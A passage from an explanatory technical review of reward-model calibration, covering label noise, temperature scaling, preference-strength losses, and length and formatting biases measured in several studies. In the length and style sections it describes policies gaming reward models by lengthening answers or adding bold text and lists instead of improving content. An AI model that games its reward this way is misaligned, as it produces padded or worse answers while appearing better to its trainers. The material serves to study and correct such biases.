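$$p' = 0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4\,p$$

| Raters who prefer A | Labels for A after 30% reversals | Best gap before | Best gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
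| 73% | 59% | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 66% | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 70% | 4.6 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 70% | No finite value | 0.85 |

The gaps shrink but stay in the same order, which fits what Shen and colleagues observed. As they reversed more labels, predictions moved towards 50%, while accuracy changed much less. With 30% of labels reversed, the UltraFeedback model kept 93.6% of its best accuracy on held-out pairs. Across all four datasets and four starting models, this share ranged from 78.9% to 95.4%.

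The reversals carry no information about how people disagree. They lower the ECE by shrinking score gaps that were too large, so the original model must have been mostly overconfident on RewardBench. If its gaps had been the right size, the same noise would have made it underconfident.

Developers can shrink the gaps without damaging the labels. They divide all scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, which leaves the ranking unchanged. They choose the $T$ that makes $\sigma(\text{gap}/T)$ best fit a set of held-out labels. If a model's gaps are 2.2 where people split 73/27, a temperature of 2.2 reduces them to 1, which matches that split.

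A single temperature can only correct an error that is similar for all pairs. If a model is overconfident about poems and underconfident about code, the best temperature is a compromise between the two.

Training labels with little disagreement may make a reward model overconfident. Annotators often disagreed in the data of Bai and colleagues, and opposing labels keep the score gaps small. A language model that judges pairs is likely to give similar pairs the same label, even where people would split 73/27. Discarding the pairs on which judges disagree can have the same effect. Without opposing labels, the gaps keep growing during training. The reward model may therefore be well calibrated for those labels but overconfident about people's preferences.

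Liu, Wang and colleagues found that datasets differ greatly in how clear their preferences are. Most preference probabilities were close to 50% in the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF but far from 50% in the Skywork preference data. Training on the Skywork data would do little to make a reward model learn small score gaps.

Careless annotators have the opposite effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and labels the rest by coin flip. The share of labels for A is then

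$$\eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

If careful raters prefer A 90% of the time and $\eta$ is 0.8, A gets 82% of the labels, so the best score gap is 1.5 instead of 2.2. A reward model that matches these labels is well calibrated to the annotators' actual choices, but it understates how often they would prefer A if they always paid attention.

Companies can estimate $\eta$ by asking annotators to label some pairs twice without telling them. If careful judgements never changed, an annotator with an $\eta$ of 0.8 would give the same answer 90% of the time. But careful people sometimes change their minds, so the model includes a separate term for this. The test doesn't require annotators to agree with each other, so it can separate carelessness from differences in taste.

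The number of passes over the data may also matter. On a second pass, the model has already partly memorised the labels, so it can widen the gaps on those pairs without learning anything that applies to new ones. *RewardUQ* trained all its models for a single pass and found low errors, which is consistent with this explanation but cannot isolate the effect of more passes.

The studies also used different test data. Bai and colleagues tested their models on pairs like those in training, while the other two studies used RewardBench, whose prompts and responses come from elsewhere. In *RewardUQ*, the chosen settings had an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and at most 0.10 on RewardBench. Some loss of calibration on unfamiliar text would explain the higher bound.

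The evidence therefore supports the view that score gaps are calibrated on familiar data with ordinary human labels, and gives good reason to doubt that they are elsewhere. To separate the causes, researchers would need to train on the same pairs with and without cleaning, for different numbers of passes. They would also need test pairs that many people have judged, so that they could compare each prediction with how opinion actually split.

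### A second meaning: comparing scores across prompts

Some researchers use the word "calibration" for a different property. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define the calibrated score of a response as the share of a language model's other responses to the same prompt that it beats:

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is a random response to prompt $x$ from the starting model. The calibrated score is essentially a percentile. For any prompt, a value of 0.9 means that the reward model scores the response above 90% of the starting model's responses.

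Balashankar and colleagues tested whether ordinary scores behave like this by training a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. They picked 10 random test prompts, generated 100 responses to each, and plotted the scores against the ranks. If the model were perfectly calibrated in this sense, all the points would lie on one diagonal line. For most prompts, the points were far from that line, and the distance varied by prompt.

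These plots are consistent with the large differences between prompts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured. The test covers only ten prompts and one reward model, but Bradley–Terry training gives no reason to expect a different result, because it leaves the prompt offsets undetermined.

A reward model whose score gaps match human preference rates exactly would usually fail this test too, so the result doesn't show that score gaps predict human preferences badly. Suppose 100 answers to "What is the capital of France?" are all correct and differ only slightly in wording. Their scores should be almost equal, and perhaps 51% of people would prefer the best answer to the worst, which corresponds to a gap of 0.04. The percentiles would still run from near 0 to near 1.

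Converting scores to percentiles therefore makes prompts comparable but discards the size of the gaps. Balashankar and colleagues prove that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the percentiles unchanged. They present this as an advantage because the reward model then only has to rank responses correctly. For the same reason, percentiles carry no information about how many people prefer one response to another.

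In practice, developers have to estimate the percentile from a limited number of responses. *InfAlign* uses 100 responses per prompt and derives a bound on the error. With that many responses, the bound puts all the estimates for a prompt within 0.14 of the true values with 95% probability.

### Does a larger gap mean a stronger preference?

A preference can be strong because many people share it or because the people who hold it care a lot. The Bradley–Terry formula concerns only how widely a preference is shared, which a perfectly calibrated score gap would measure. Developers often want to measure how much people care as well, because a policy should avoid a serious error even if that means giving up several small improvements.

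Training on plain choices may still teach a model something about how strongly people prefer a response. *ResponseRank*, the study by Kaufmann and colleagues that used response times to estimate preference strength, discusses this possibility. People choose more consistently when the difference between two responses matters more to them. Labels therefore conflict more often for pairs with a small difference, which keeps their score gaps smaller than those of pairs with a large difference.

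Score gaps can also add up across features that several pairs share. Suppose 73% of raters prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, and 73% prefer a clear answer to a confusing one. A reward model that learns a gap of 1 for each feature will score a correct and clear answer 2 points above an incorrect and confusing one, even if no rater compared such a pair.

Both arguments depend on how people make mistakes. Raters agree about some unimportant differences because they are easy to see. If two answers are identical except for a typo, 99% of raters might pick the clean one, and the best-fitting score gap would be 4.6. Raters can also miss an important difference, as in Xing's account of inattention, and the gap is then too small. The second argument also assumes that the effects of different features add together.

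Most pairs also have only one label, which may be too few to reveal inconsistency. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore look for other signs of preference strength, and they use agreement between annotators in their text experiments. They also propose the Pearson distance correlation, which measures whether the learned differences in quality are proportional to the true ones, separately from whether the ranking is correct.

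### Training on how strong the preference is

Developers can also simply ask raters how strong their preferences are. For Meta's Llama 2 chat models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, had annotators mark each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. They then subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap inside the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

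In the version with large margins, the margin $m$ is 3 for the strongest preference and falls to 2, 1 and 0 for weaker ones. In the version with small margins, it runs from 1 down to 0. A pair with a margin of 3 needs a score gap of 3 to reach the loss that a pair without a margin has at a gap of 0. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the preference is stronger.

The margin improved accuracy slightly on the pairs with the clearest preferences, but a large margin hurt accuracy on similar responses. It also made the scores more extreme, splitting them into a high group and a low group. Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to this kind of change in the scores.

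Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, use the strength as a multiplier instead:

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. This scaled loss has the same effect as including a strongly preferred pair three times in the data.

The two losses affect calibration differently. Suppose that 73% of raters prefer A, the rest prefer B, and all of them report the same strength. The best gap is the one at which the opposing labels balance:

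| Loss | Best gap | Preference that the gap implies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 1.0 | 73% |
| Margin of 1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Margin of 3 | 3.5 | 97% |
| Scaled, with any multiplier | 1.0 | 73% |

With a margin in the loss, the sigmoid of the score gap no longer gives the share of people who prefer A. A single temperature cannot correct this, because the size of the distortion depends on the margin, which differs between pairs.

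The scaled loss keeps the correct gap in this example only because all the raters report the same strength. If they don't, it counts strong preferences as extra votes. In the earlier college-admissions chatbot example, 80% of students slightly preferred not to read about the Pell Grant and 20% strongly wanted to. With multipliers of 1 and 3, the weighted vote is 0.8 against 0.6, and the gap in favour of leaving the grant out falls from 1.39 to 0.29. This moves the score towards average benefit and away from the share of people who prefer each response. The result doesn't reverse, because the scale stops at 3 while the minority's benefit was 20 times as large.

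If all raters agree, the scaled loss still has no finite best gap. A larger multiplier makes the gap grow faster, so stronger preferences tend to have larger gaps when training stops.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also compared Bradley–Terry training with regression, which trains a model to predict a numerical rating. Such comparisons are usually unfair because Bradley–Terry training needs preferences and regression needs ratings, and the two tend to come from different datasets. Wang and colleagues collected preferences for pairs of responses in HelpSteer2, which already had ratings, and trained both kinds of model from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

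The best regression model, trained only on helpfulness ratings, scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The scaled Bradley–Terry model scored 92.7, higher than the plain and margin versions. The 0.3-point gap between the regression and scaled models is too small to matter on a test of about 3,000 pairs. The researchers got the best result, 94.1, by combining the methods. They trained a model on the ratings, then on the preferences with the scaled loss, and finally extrapolated its weights further in the direction of that training.

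The two methods therefore rank responses about equally well, but their gaps have different units. A gap of 1 means a predicted difference of one point on the rating scale in the regression model, and a predicted 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred in a plain Bradley–Terry model. RewardBench tests only the ranking, so we can't use this comparison to determine which model's gaps better match the strength of preferences.

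Another approach treats the answers as ordered categories, such as "slightly better" and "much better", and lets a model learn the boundaries between them from the data. If the boundary for "much better" is at 1.5, a pair with a score gap of 1 would get that label or a stronger one with probability $\sigma(1 - 1.5)$, or about 38%.

A 2026 study of training on such ordinal feedback reports 433 ranking errors for the baseline and 282 for the new method. The average margin of an error, which is how far the wrong response scored above the right one, fell from 3.827 to 0.501, so the new model at first appears much less confident when it makes mistakes.

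The number of errors fell by 35%. If both models were tested on the same pairs, their error counts can be compared directly because they don't depend on the scale of the scores. The average margin does depend on the scale, so dividing all of the baseline's scores by 7.6 would reduce it by the same amount without correcting any errors. Different losses can easily produce different scales. For example, adding a margin to the loss changes the best gap. To compare the average margins, researchers would have to divide each one by the same model's average gap over all test pairs, or fit a temperature to each model first. Without such a correction, the figures are evidence of a better ranking, but not of milder errors.

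## How much does the score depend on length?

Length is the best-documented example of a feature that a reward head can score in place of quality. If raters tend to choose longer responses, whether because they are more informative or only because they are longer, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring longer responses higher.

### Early measurements

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses and was told to make one of them, for example, unhelpful, so no person judged the pairs. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset and then used it to train a policy with PPO.

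| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average output before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the score gain that came from longer outputs | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
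| Win rate over the starting model, length as the reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Always picking the longer response would match the labels only 56% to 63% of the time, but the learned scores followed length closely. For each prompt, the researchers generated eight responses and calculated the Pearson correlation between length and score, which is 1 if the score rises in a straight line with length and 0 if there is no linear relation. The average correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.72.

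*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes this as reward models amplifying a mild imbalance in the data. That fairly describes what a policy encounters in training, but the two figures measure different things. A correlation compares the effect of length with everything else that moves the score. If a head learned only a bonus for each extra word, its correlation with length would be 1, however small the bonus. The WebGPT model comes close to this case. It has the highest correlation and the lowest accuracy of the three, and its correlation is high partly because it had learned little else.

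Singhal and colleagues examined where PPO's gains came from by grouping outputs into 20-token length bins, such as 100 to 120 tokens, and comparing scores before and after training within each bin. If scores don't rise within bins, any overall gain must come from a shift to longer answers. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins.

The 98% figure for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because PPO lengthened the outputs so much that few length bins contained answers from both models. When a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, longer outputs accounted for about 85% of the gain. On Stack, about half of the gain remained when answers of similar length were compared. The starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could not gain much by writing more.

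The researchers then removed the reward model altogether and rewarded length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\text{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response and $L$ is a target between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. The reward is highest at the target and falls on either side. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared the trained policies' outputs with the starting model's. The policies trained on length alone won about as often as those trained with a learned reward model.

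These simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers took the longest of eight responses from the starting model, the WebGPT and RLCD outputs were longer than those of the length-trained policies, yet they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Length training without a KL penalty also did worse on these two datasets, at 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to fill the extra space with description, which would mean that rewarding length also improved the content.

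Relying on length also caused errors. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap of each training pair over several passes through the data, and most gaps stayed near zero. In the overwhelming majority of pairs where the reward model confidently gave the wrong response a higher score, that response was the longer one.

### Open reward models in 2024

Singhal and colleagues trained their own reward models, each on one dataset. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured 33 open Bradley–Terry models released by other developers. They computed the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values, between score and length over all the responses in RewardBench. The absolute correlation averaged 0.293, with a large spread of 0.184 between models. Taking absolute values counts a preference for short responses the same as a preference for long ones,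 and the 33 models included both kinds.

Huang and colleagues also tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models on answers that five language models had given to the same prompts. Each language model had answered under three instructions: a normal one, one asking for as much detail as possible, and one asking for as few words as possible. For eight of the ten reward models, a language model's win rate depended heavily on the instruction it had received. The same eight did poorly on 17 pairs designed to expose length bias. But the instructions change an answer's content as well as its length, so a change in the win rate isn't always a mistake.

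### Five reward models in 2026

More recently, Fein and colleagues tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline, but start from different language models: Llama with 8 billion parameters, Qwen with 8 billion and Qwen with 0.6 billion. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is a 2023 model from OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa, an older language model designed for analysing text. The OpenAssistant model scores 26.4% on RewardBench 2, about what guessing would give.

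Their length test uses GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because a solution can be made longer and still be correct. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked one wrong and one correct solution for each problem, averaging 184 and 171 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context but the same answer, raising its average length to 477 words. Each reward model compared the wrong solution with each correct version. If length had no effect, it would pick the correct solution equally often in either version.

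| Reward model | Picks the concise correct solution over the wrong one | Picks the verbose correct solution over the wrong one | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was much longer. The four newer models instead made more errors when the correct solution was verbose. The Allen Institute's model, for example, preferred the wrong solution in 19% of comparisons when the correct one was concise and 44% when it was verbose.

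A reward model can reasonably score a verbose solution below a concise one, since few people want 477 words on a school problem that takes 171. But a verbose correct solution is still more useful than a wrong one, and in many comparisons the penalty for verbosity was large enough that the wrong solution scored higher.

The rewriting model may also have introduced mistakes into some solutions, which would justify lower scores. Such mistakes cannot explain the differences between reward models, because all five scored the same texts.

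Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to data curation, since the developers of the newer models selected training pairs partly to remove the preference for length. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare versions of the same model trained with and without such selection. The starting model also seems to matter, because accuracy fell by 7.5 to 13.9 points across the three Skywork models, which share a pipeline.

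### Why the measures disagree

On RewardBench 2, longer responses tended to get higher scores from all five models, even the four that penalised verbose solutions on GSM8K. The correlation was much weaker among responses to a single prompt.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all prompts together | AlpacaEval, within each prompt | GSM8K, within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
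| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

For RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues calculated *pooled* correlations between length and score, using the responses to all prompts together. For AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, they generated 64 responses to each of 512 prompts, calculated a separate correlation for each prompt and averaged the results. They did the same for 807 GSM8K problems.

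A pooled correlation can be high even when length has no effect on the ranking of responses to any prompt. Suppose a reward model scores three responses to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Lengths in words | Scores | Correlation within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | 10, 20, 30 | 1, 2, 1 | 0 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 150, 200, 250 | 3, 4, 3 | 0 |
| Plan a two-week trip | 400, 500, 600 | 5, 6, 5 | 0 |

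For each prompt, the shortest and longest responses get the same score and the middle one gets the highest. But the correlation between length and score over all nine responses is 0.92, because the prompts that call for longer answers also have higher scores overall. Those differences between prompts are prompt offsets, which cancel in every score gap between responses to the same prompt.

Fein and colleagues found that, for the AlpacaEval responses, the average absolute correlation across the five models was 0.316 when they pooled the prompts and 0.10 within prompts. The responses and scores were the same, so the difference comes from whether the prompts were pooled. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-N. The pooled figure matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to filter a dataset.

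A low within-prompt correlation doesn't prove that a reward model ignores length, either. The Allen Institute's model has a correlation of only 0.030 on GSM8K, yet its accuracy fell by 25 points when the correct solutions were rewritten to be almost three times as long. Ordinary samples from one language model vary less in length than these rewrites, and their length may also be related to their correctness. If longer attempts are more often correct, higher scores for correctness could offset a penalty for length. A policy in training can also move well outside the range of the starting model's samples, so its developers also need to know how the score responds to deliberate padding.

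These distinctions also affect comparisons over time. Singhal and colleagues measured correlations within prompts, so their 0.55 to 0.72 should be compared with the 2026 figure of 0.10. The choice of prompts and responses may explain part of this apparent improvement, since even the 2023 DeBERTa model has a correlation of only 0.168 on the AlpacaEval responses. Huang and colleagues' 0.293 is a pooled figure, and the pooled figures for 2026 range from 0.267 to 0.611, so there is no clear improvement, though the two studies used different benchmarks.

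Correlations also don't reveal how many points an extra word is worth. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) estimates this from pairwise choices:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta_{\text{len}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the reward model prefers a given response, $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is how many more tokens that response has than the other, and $\beta_0$ gives the preference at equal length. On pairs of short scenarios from a test of utilitarian judgement, every reward model preferred the longer text, with $\beta_1$ between 0.07 and 0.14 per token. At 0.1 per token, ten extra tokens would raise the preference for a response from 50% to 73%.

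Setting the length difference to zero in the calculation changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The two kinds of scenario had almost the same average length, 14.4 and 14.7 words, so a preference for longer text helped about as often as it hurt. A benchmark with balanced lengths can therefore miss a substantial length effect. However, the estimate applies to texts of about 15 words, and the effect per token is probably much smaller in long answers.

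### When people want a longer answer

People often prefer longer answers because those answers contain more of what they asked for. A reward model whose scores didn't reflect this would predict their choices badly, so a link between length and score is not necessarily a defect.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) develop this objection. They divide the quality of a response into two parts. *Desirability* covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. They estimate information mass with conditional entropy, which doesn't increase when text is repeated.

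The main experiments use GPT-4 as the judge instead of a scalar reward head. In these tests, GPT-4 favoured answers with more content, but not answers that were merely longer. An answer repeated three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost, at about the same information mass as the originals. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones.

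People had similar preferences. They preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, and its detailed answers 61.6% of the time. Length may explain part of this, because the figures were closer to 50% (29.6% and 56.0%) when the researchers compared the same answers with others of similar length. But a gap remained, so the instructions to be concise or detailed must have changed something besides length that people cared about.

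Hu and colleagues also had ten common reward models score the three kinds of answer. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. People preferred the answers in the same order, although Hu and colleagues present the models' scores as evidence of length bias.

The gaps are also roughly as large as human preferences would predict. On a calibrated Bradley–Terry scale, the human win rates correspond to a gap of 2.1 between ordinary and concise answers, and 0.5 between detailed and ordinary ones. The ten models' average gaps were 2.1 and 0.9. This comparison is crude, because the models use different scales and the averages don't show differences between prompts. It suggests at most that the models overvalued the step from ordinary to detailed, and gives little reason to think they undervalued concise answers.

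Removing every effect of length can therefore make a judge less accurate. Humans preferred the concise answers 10.8% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 16.0% of the time. A standard statistical correction for length raised GPT-4's figure to 35.2%, much further from the human figure.

But people don't always want more information. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer that discussed context and nuance for more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The long answer contained more information by the entropy measure, so that measure cannot show whether the information was useful.

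### Separating useful length from padding

Lamparth and colleagues give a formal definition of a spurious feature that can be applied to length. Length is spurious if, among responses to the same prompt that match on every other listed feature, the expected true reward is the same at every length:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) \mid x,\ \text{other features of } y\big] \ \text{does not depend on length}$$

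Whether length counts as a legitimate signal depends on which other features are on the list and which responses are being compared. If the list has no measure of how much relevant information a response contains, length stands in for it and counts as legitimate. Once that measure is added, length may have nothing left to predict. The same feature can also be informative among carefully written answers but spurious among padded ones.

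In practice, researchers can separate the two by changing length and content independently and comparing the change in score with human judgements:

| Change to a response | Desired effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Add repetition or filler | No increase |
| Add relevant detail that people want | An increase in line with human preference |
| Replace filler with relevant detail at the same length | An increase |
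| Pad a correct answer, then compare it with a wrong one | The correct answer still scores higher |

The first two changes make a response longer, so a reward model that rewards only length would score both higher. The third keeps length fixed, so any rise in the score must come from the content. The last allows for a moderate penalty for padding, but not one that outweighs correctness.

Fein and colleagues' GSM8K test covers the last change, and all four recent models fell short on it to some degree. Hu and colleagues' pasted answers are an example of the first change, but the judge in their main experiment was GPT-4, not a scalar reward head. The ten reward models scored only concise, ordinary and detailed answers, in which length and information rise together, so their scores fit either explanation. To decide between the explanations for open-ended prompts, researchers would need to score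 padded and more informative versions of the same answers, and ask people which versions they prefer. They would need many kinds of prompt, because a paragraph of background that improves an explanation of vaccines is only padding in an answer about the capital of France.

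## How much does the score depend on formatting and writing style?

Longer answers often have more headings, lists and bold text, so the measured effect of length on the score is partly an effect of formatting. Researchers separate style from content by writing the same answer in several styles and comparing the scores.

### The same answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (2024) is a widely used test of this kind. It has about 1,330 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety, according to *AdaJudge* (2026). Each prompt comes with a correct response and an incorrect one that differ subtly in content.

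In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues describe how the styles come about. The original responses are detailed and use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. A language model rewrites each response in two plainer styles, one detailed but without formatting and one short. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed, plain | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
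|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has a more elaborate style than the wrong answer in the Easy pairs, the same style in the Normal pairs, and a less elaborate style in the Hard pairs.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for correctness and $s$ points for the more elaborate style. The correct answer leads by $1+s$ in an Easy pair, by 1 in a Normal pair and by $1-s$ in a Hard pair. If $s$ is 0.5, the correct answer scores higher in all three, but if $s$ is 1.5, the wrong answer scores half a point higher in the Hard pair.

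Real score gaps vary from pair to pair, so accuracy falls gradually as $s$ grows. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate in all three groups, and one that scored at random would get 50% in each. Difficult questions alone can't push accuracy below 50%, so accuracy below that on Hard means the wrong answer's style outweighs the correct answer's content in more than half of the pairs.

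*RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat random guessing when the worse response had the more appealing style. Models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) did better than those with a scalar head. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The change in the model's probability of giving a response can then serve as that response's score.

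Two studies from 2026 give detailed figures. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model five times on an open Skywork preference dataset, using a different random seed each time. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues tested five older reward models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork preferences | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 88.4% | 73.7% | 47.5% |
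| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | 86.5% | 71.6% | 44.9% |
| GRM, Llama 3 8B | 82.2% | 71.8% | 49.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| BTRM, Qwen 2 7B | 90.7% | 71.0% | 37.1% |

All six models score below 50% on Hard. The overall average doesn't show this. The Gemma model averages 66.9%, but so would a model that ignored style and scored 66.9% in every group.

For the Gemma model, we estimate that style affects the score somewhat more than correctness does. The log-odds of ranking a pair correctly are 1.96 on Easy, 0.88 on Normal and −0.31 on Hard. They fall by nearly the same amount at each step, 1.1 and then 1.2, as they would if style added a roughly fixed bonus of that size. Correctness alone contributes 0.88, the log-odds on Normal.

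The best current models probably do much better. Wang and colleagues describe the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as state-of-the-art in robustness to length and formatting on this benchmark. The Gemma result comes from ordinary Bradley–Terry training on a popular open dataset, which is still how many developers build reward models.

*RM-Bench* doesn't fully separate formatting from length. In two of the three Hard comparisons, the correct answer is short and the wrong one is detailed. Only the third, between a detailed plain answer and a detailed Markdown answer, mainly tests the effect of formatting.

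### One feature at a time

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied length and six narrower features: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". For each of the six, they collected responses that had the feature and removed it, creating 200 otherwise identical pairs. A reward model that ignored the feature would pick each version about half the time.

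| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |

The figures show how often each judge picked the version with the feature. FsfairX and OffsetBias are Bradley–Terry models, and ArmoRM combines separate scores for several qualities. All three scored bold text higher in most pairs, but the other features had mixed effects. Emojis, for example, lowered the score in most of FsfairX's comparisons. OffsetBias is FsfairX with further training against several other biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger.

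These percentages show how often a feature raises the score, but not by how much. When two texts are otherwise identical, a bonus of 0.01 points is enough to make one score higher. A reward model could score the bold version higher 95% of the time and still never score a bold wrong answer above a plain correct one. The Hard pairs in *RM-Bench* are better evidence that the bonuses are large.

Zhang and colleagues studied human preferences using about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, rather than asking people to judge these 200-pair sets. Winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Winning responses were also more likely to contain bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings. GPT-4 showed the same preferences in other datasets, usually more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not.

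The votes come from ordinary conversations, in which a response with a list may also be more complete or better organised, so they can't show whether FsfairX rewards bold text more than people do.

How judges rate responses may matter too. The differences were smaller in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately and the average determined the label. Judges for the other datasets made one overall judgement, which a good first impression can influence more easily.

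### How little biased data is enough

Zhang and colleagues also created format preferences on purpose. They took UltraFeedback pairs with a clear difference in rating and removed every example with bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same text without that formatting. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the mixture for one pass.

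| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Picks the bold version | Picks the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most 500 pairs. So few pairs can have a large effect because the rest of the data contains no bold text or lists, and therefore no pairs in which those features lose. The two responses in an added pair also differ only in the feature, so the reward model can lower its loss on that pair only by rewarding the feature.

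The first row suggests that removing the examples doesn't fully remove the preference for bold text. But with only 200 test pairs, a reward model with no preference would often get a result between 43% and 57%, so 57.5% is weak evidence.

### What the policy does with a format bonus

A policy can add bold text much more easily than it can improve its reasoning. Even best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged, can turn an occasional habit into a constant one. Suppose 30% of a language model's responses contain bold text and the reward model's bonus for it outweighs everything else. The selected response contains bold text unless all N candidates lack it:

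$$1 - 0.7^{N}$$

That happens 76% of the time with 4 candidates and 99.7% of the time with 16. A smaller bonus would produce a smaller shift. Zhang and colleagues list best-of-N among the methods that exploit format preferences.

The first training experiment used DPO on a fixed set of responses. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model scored them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. The experiment compared four reward models, three trained on the filtered data plus added pairs with bold text, lists or both, and one trained on the filtered data alone. All four made the policy use more bold text and lists than before, including the one trained without added pairs.

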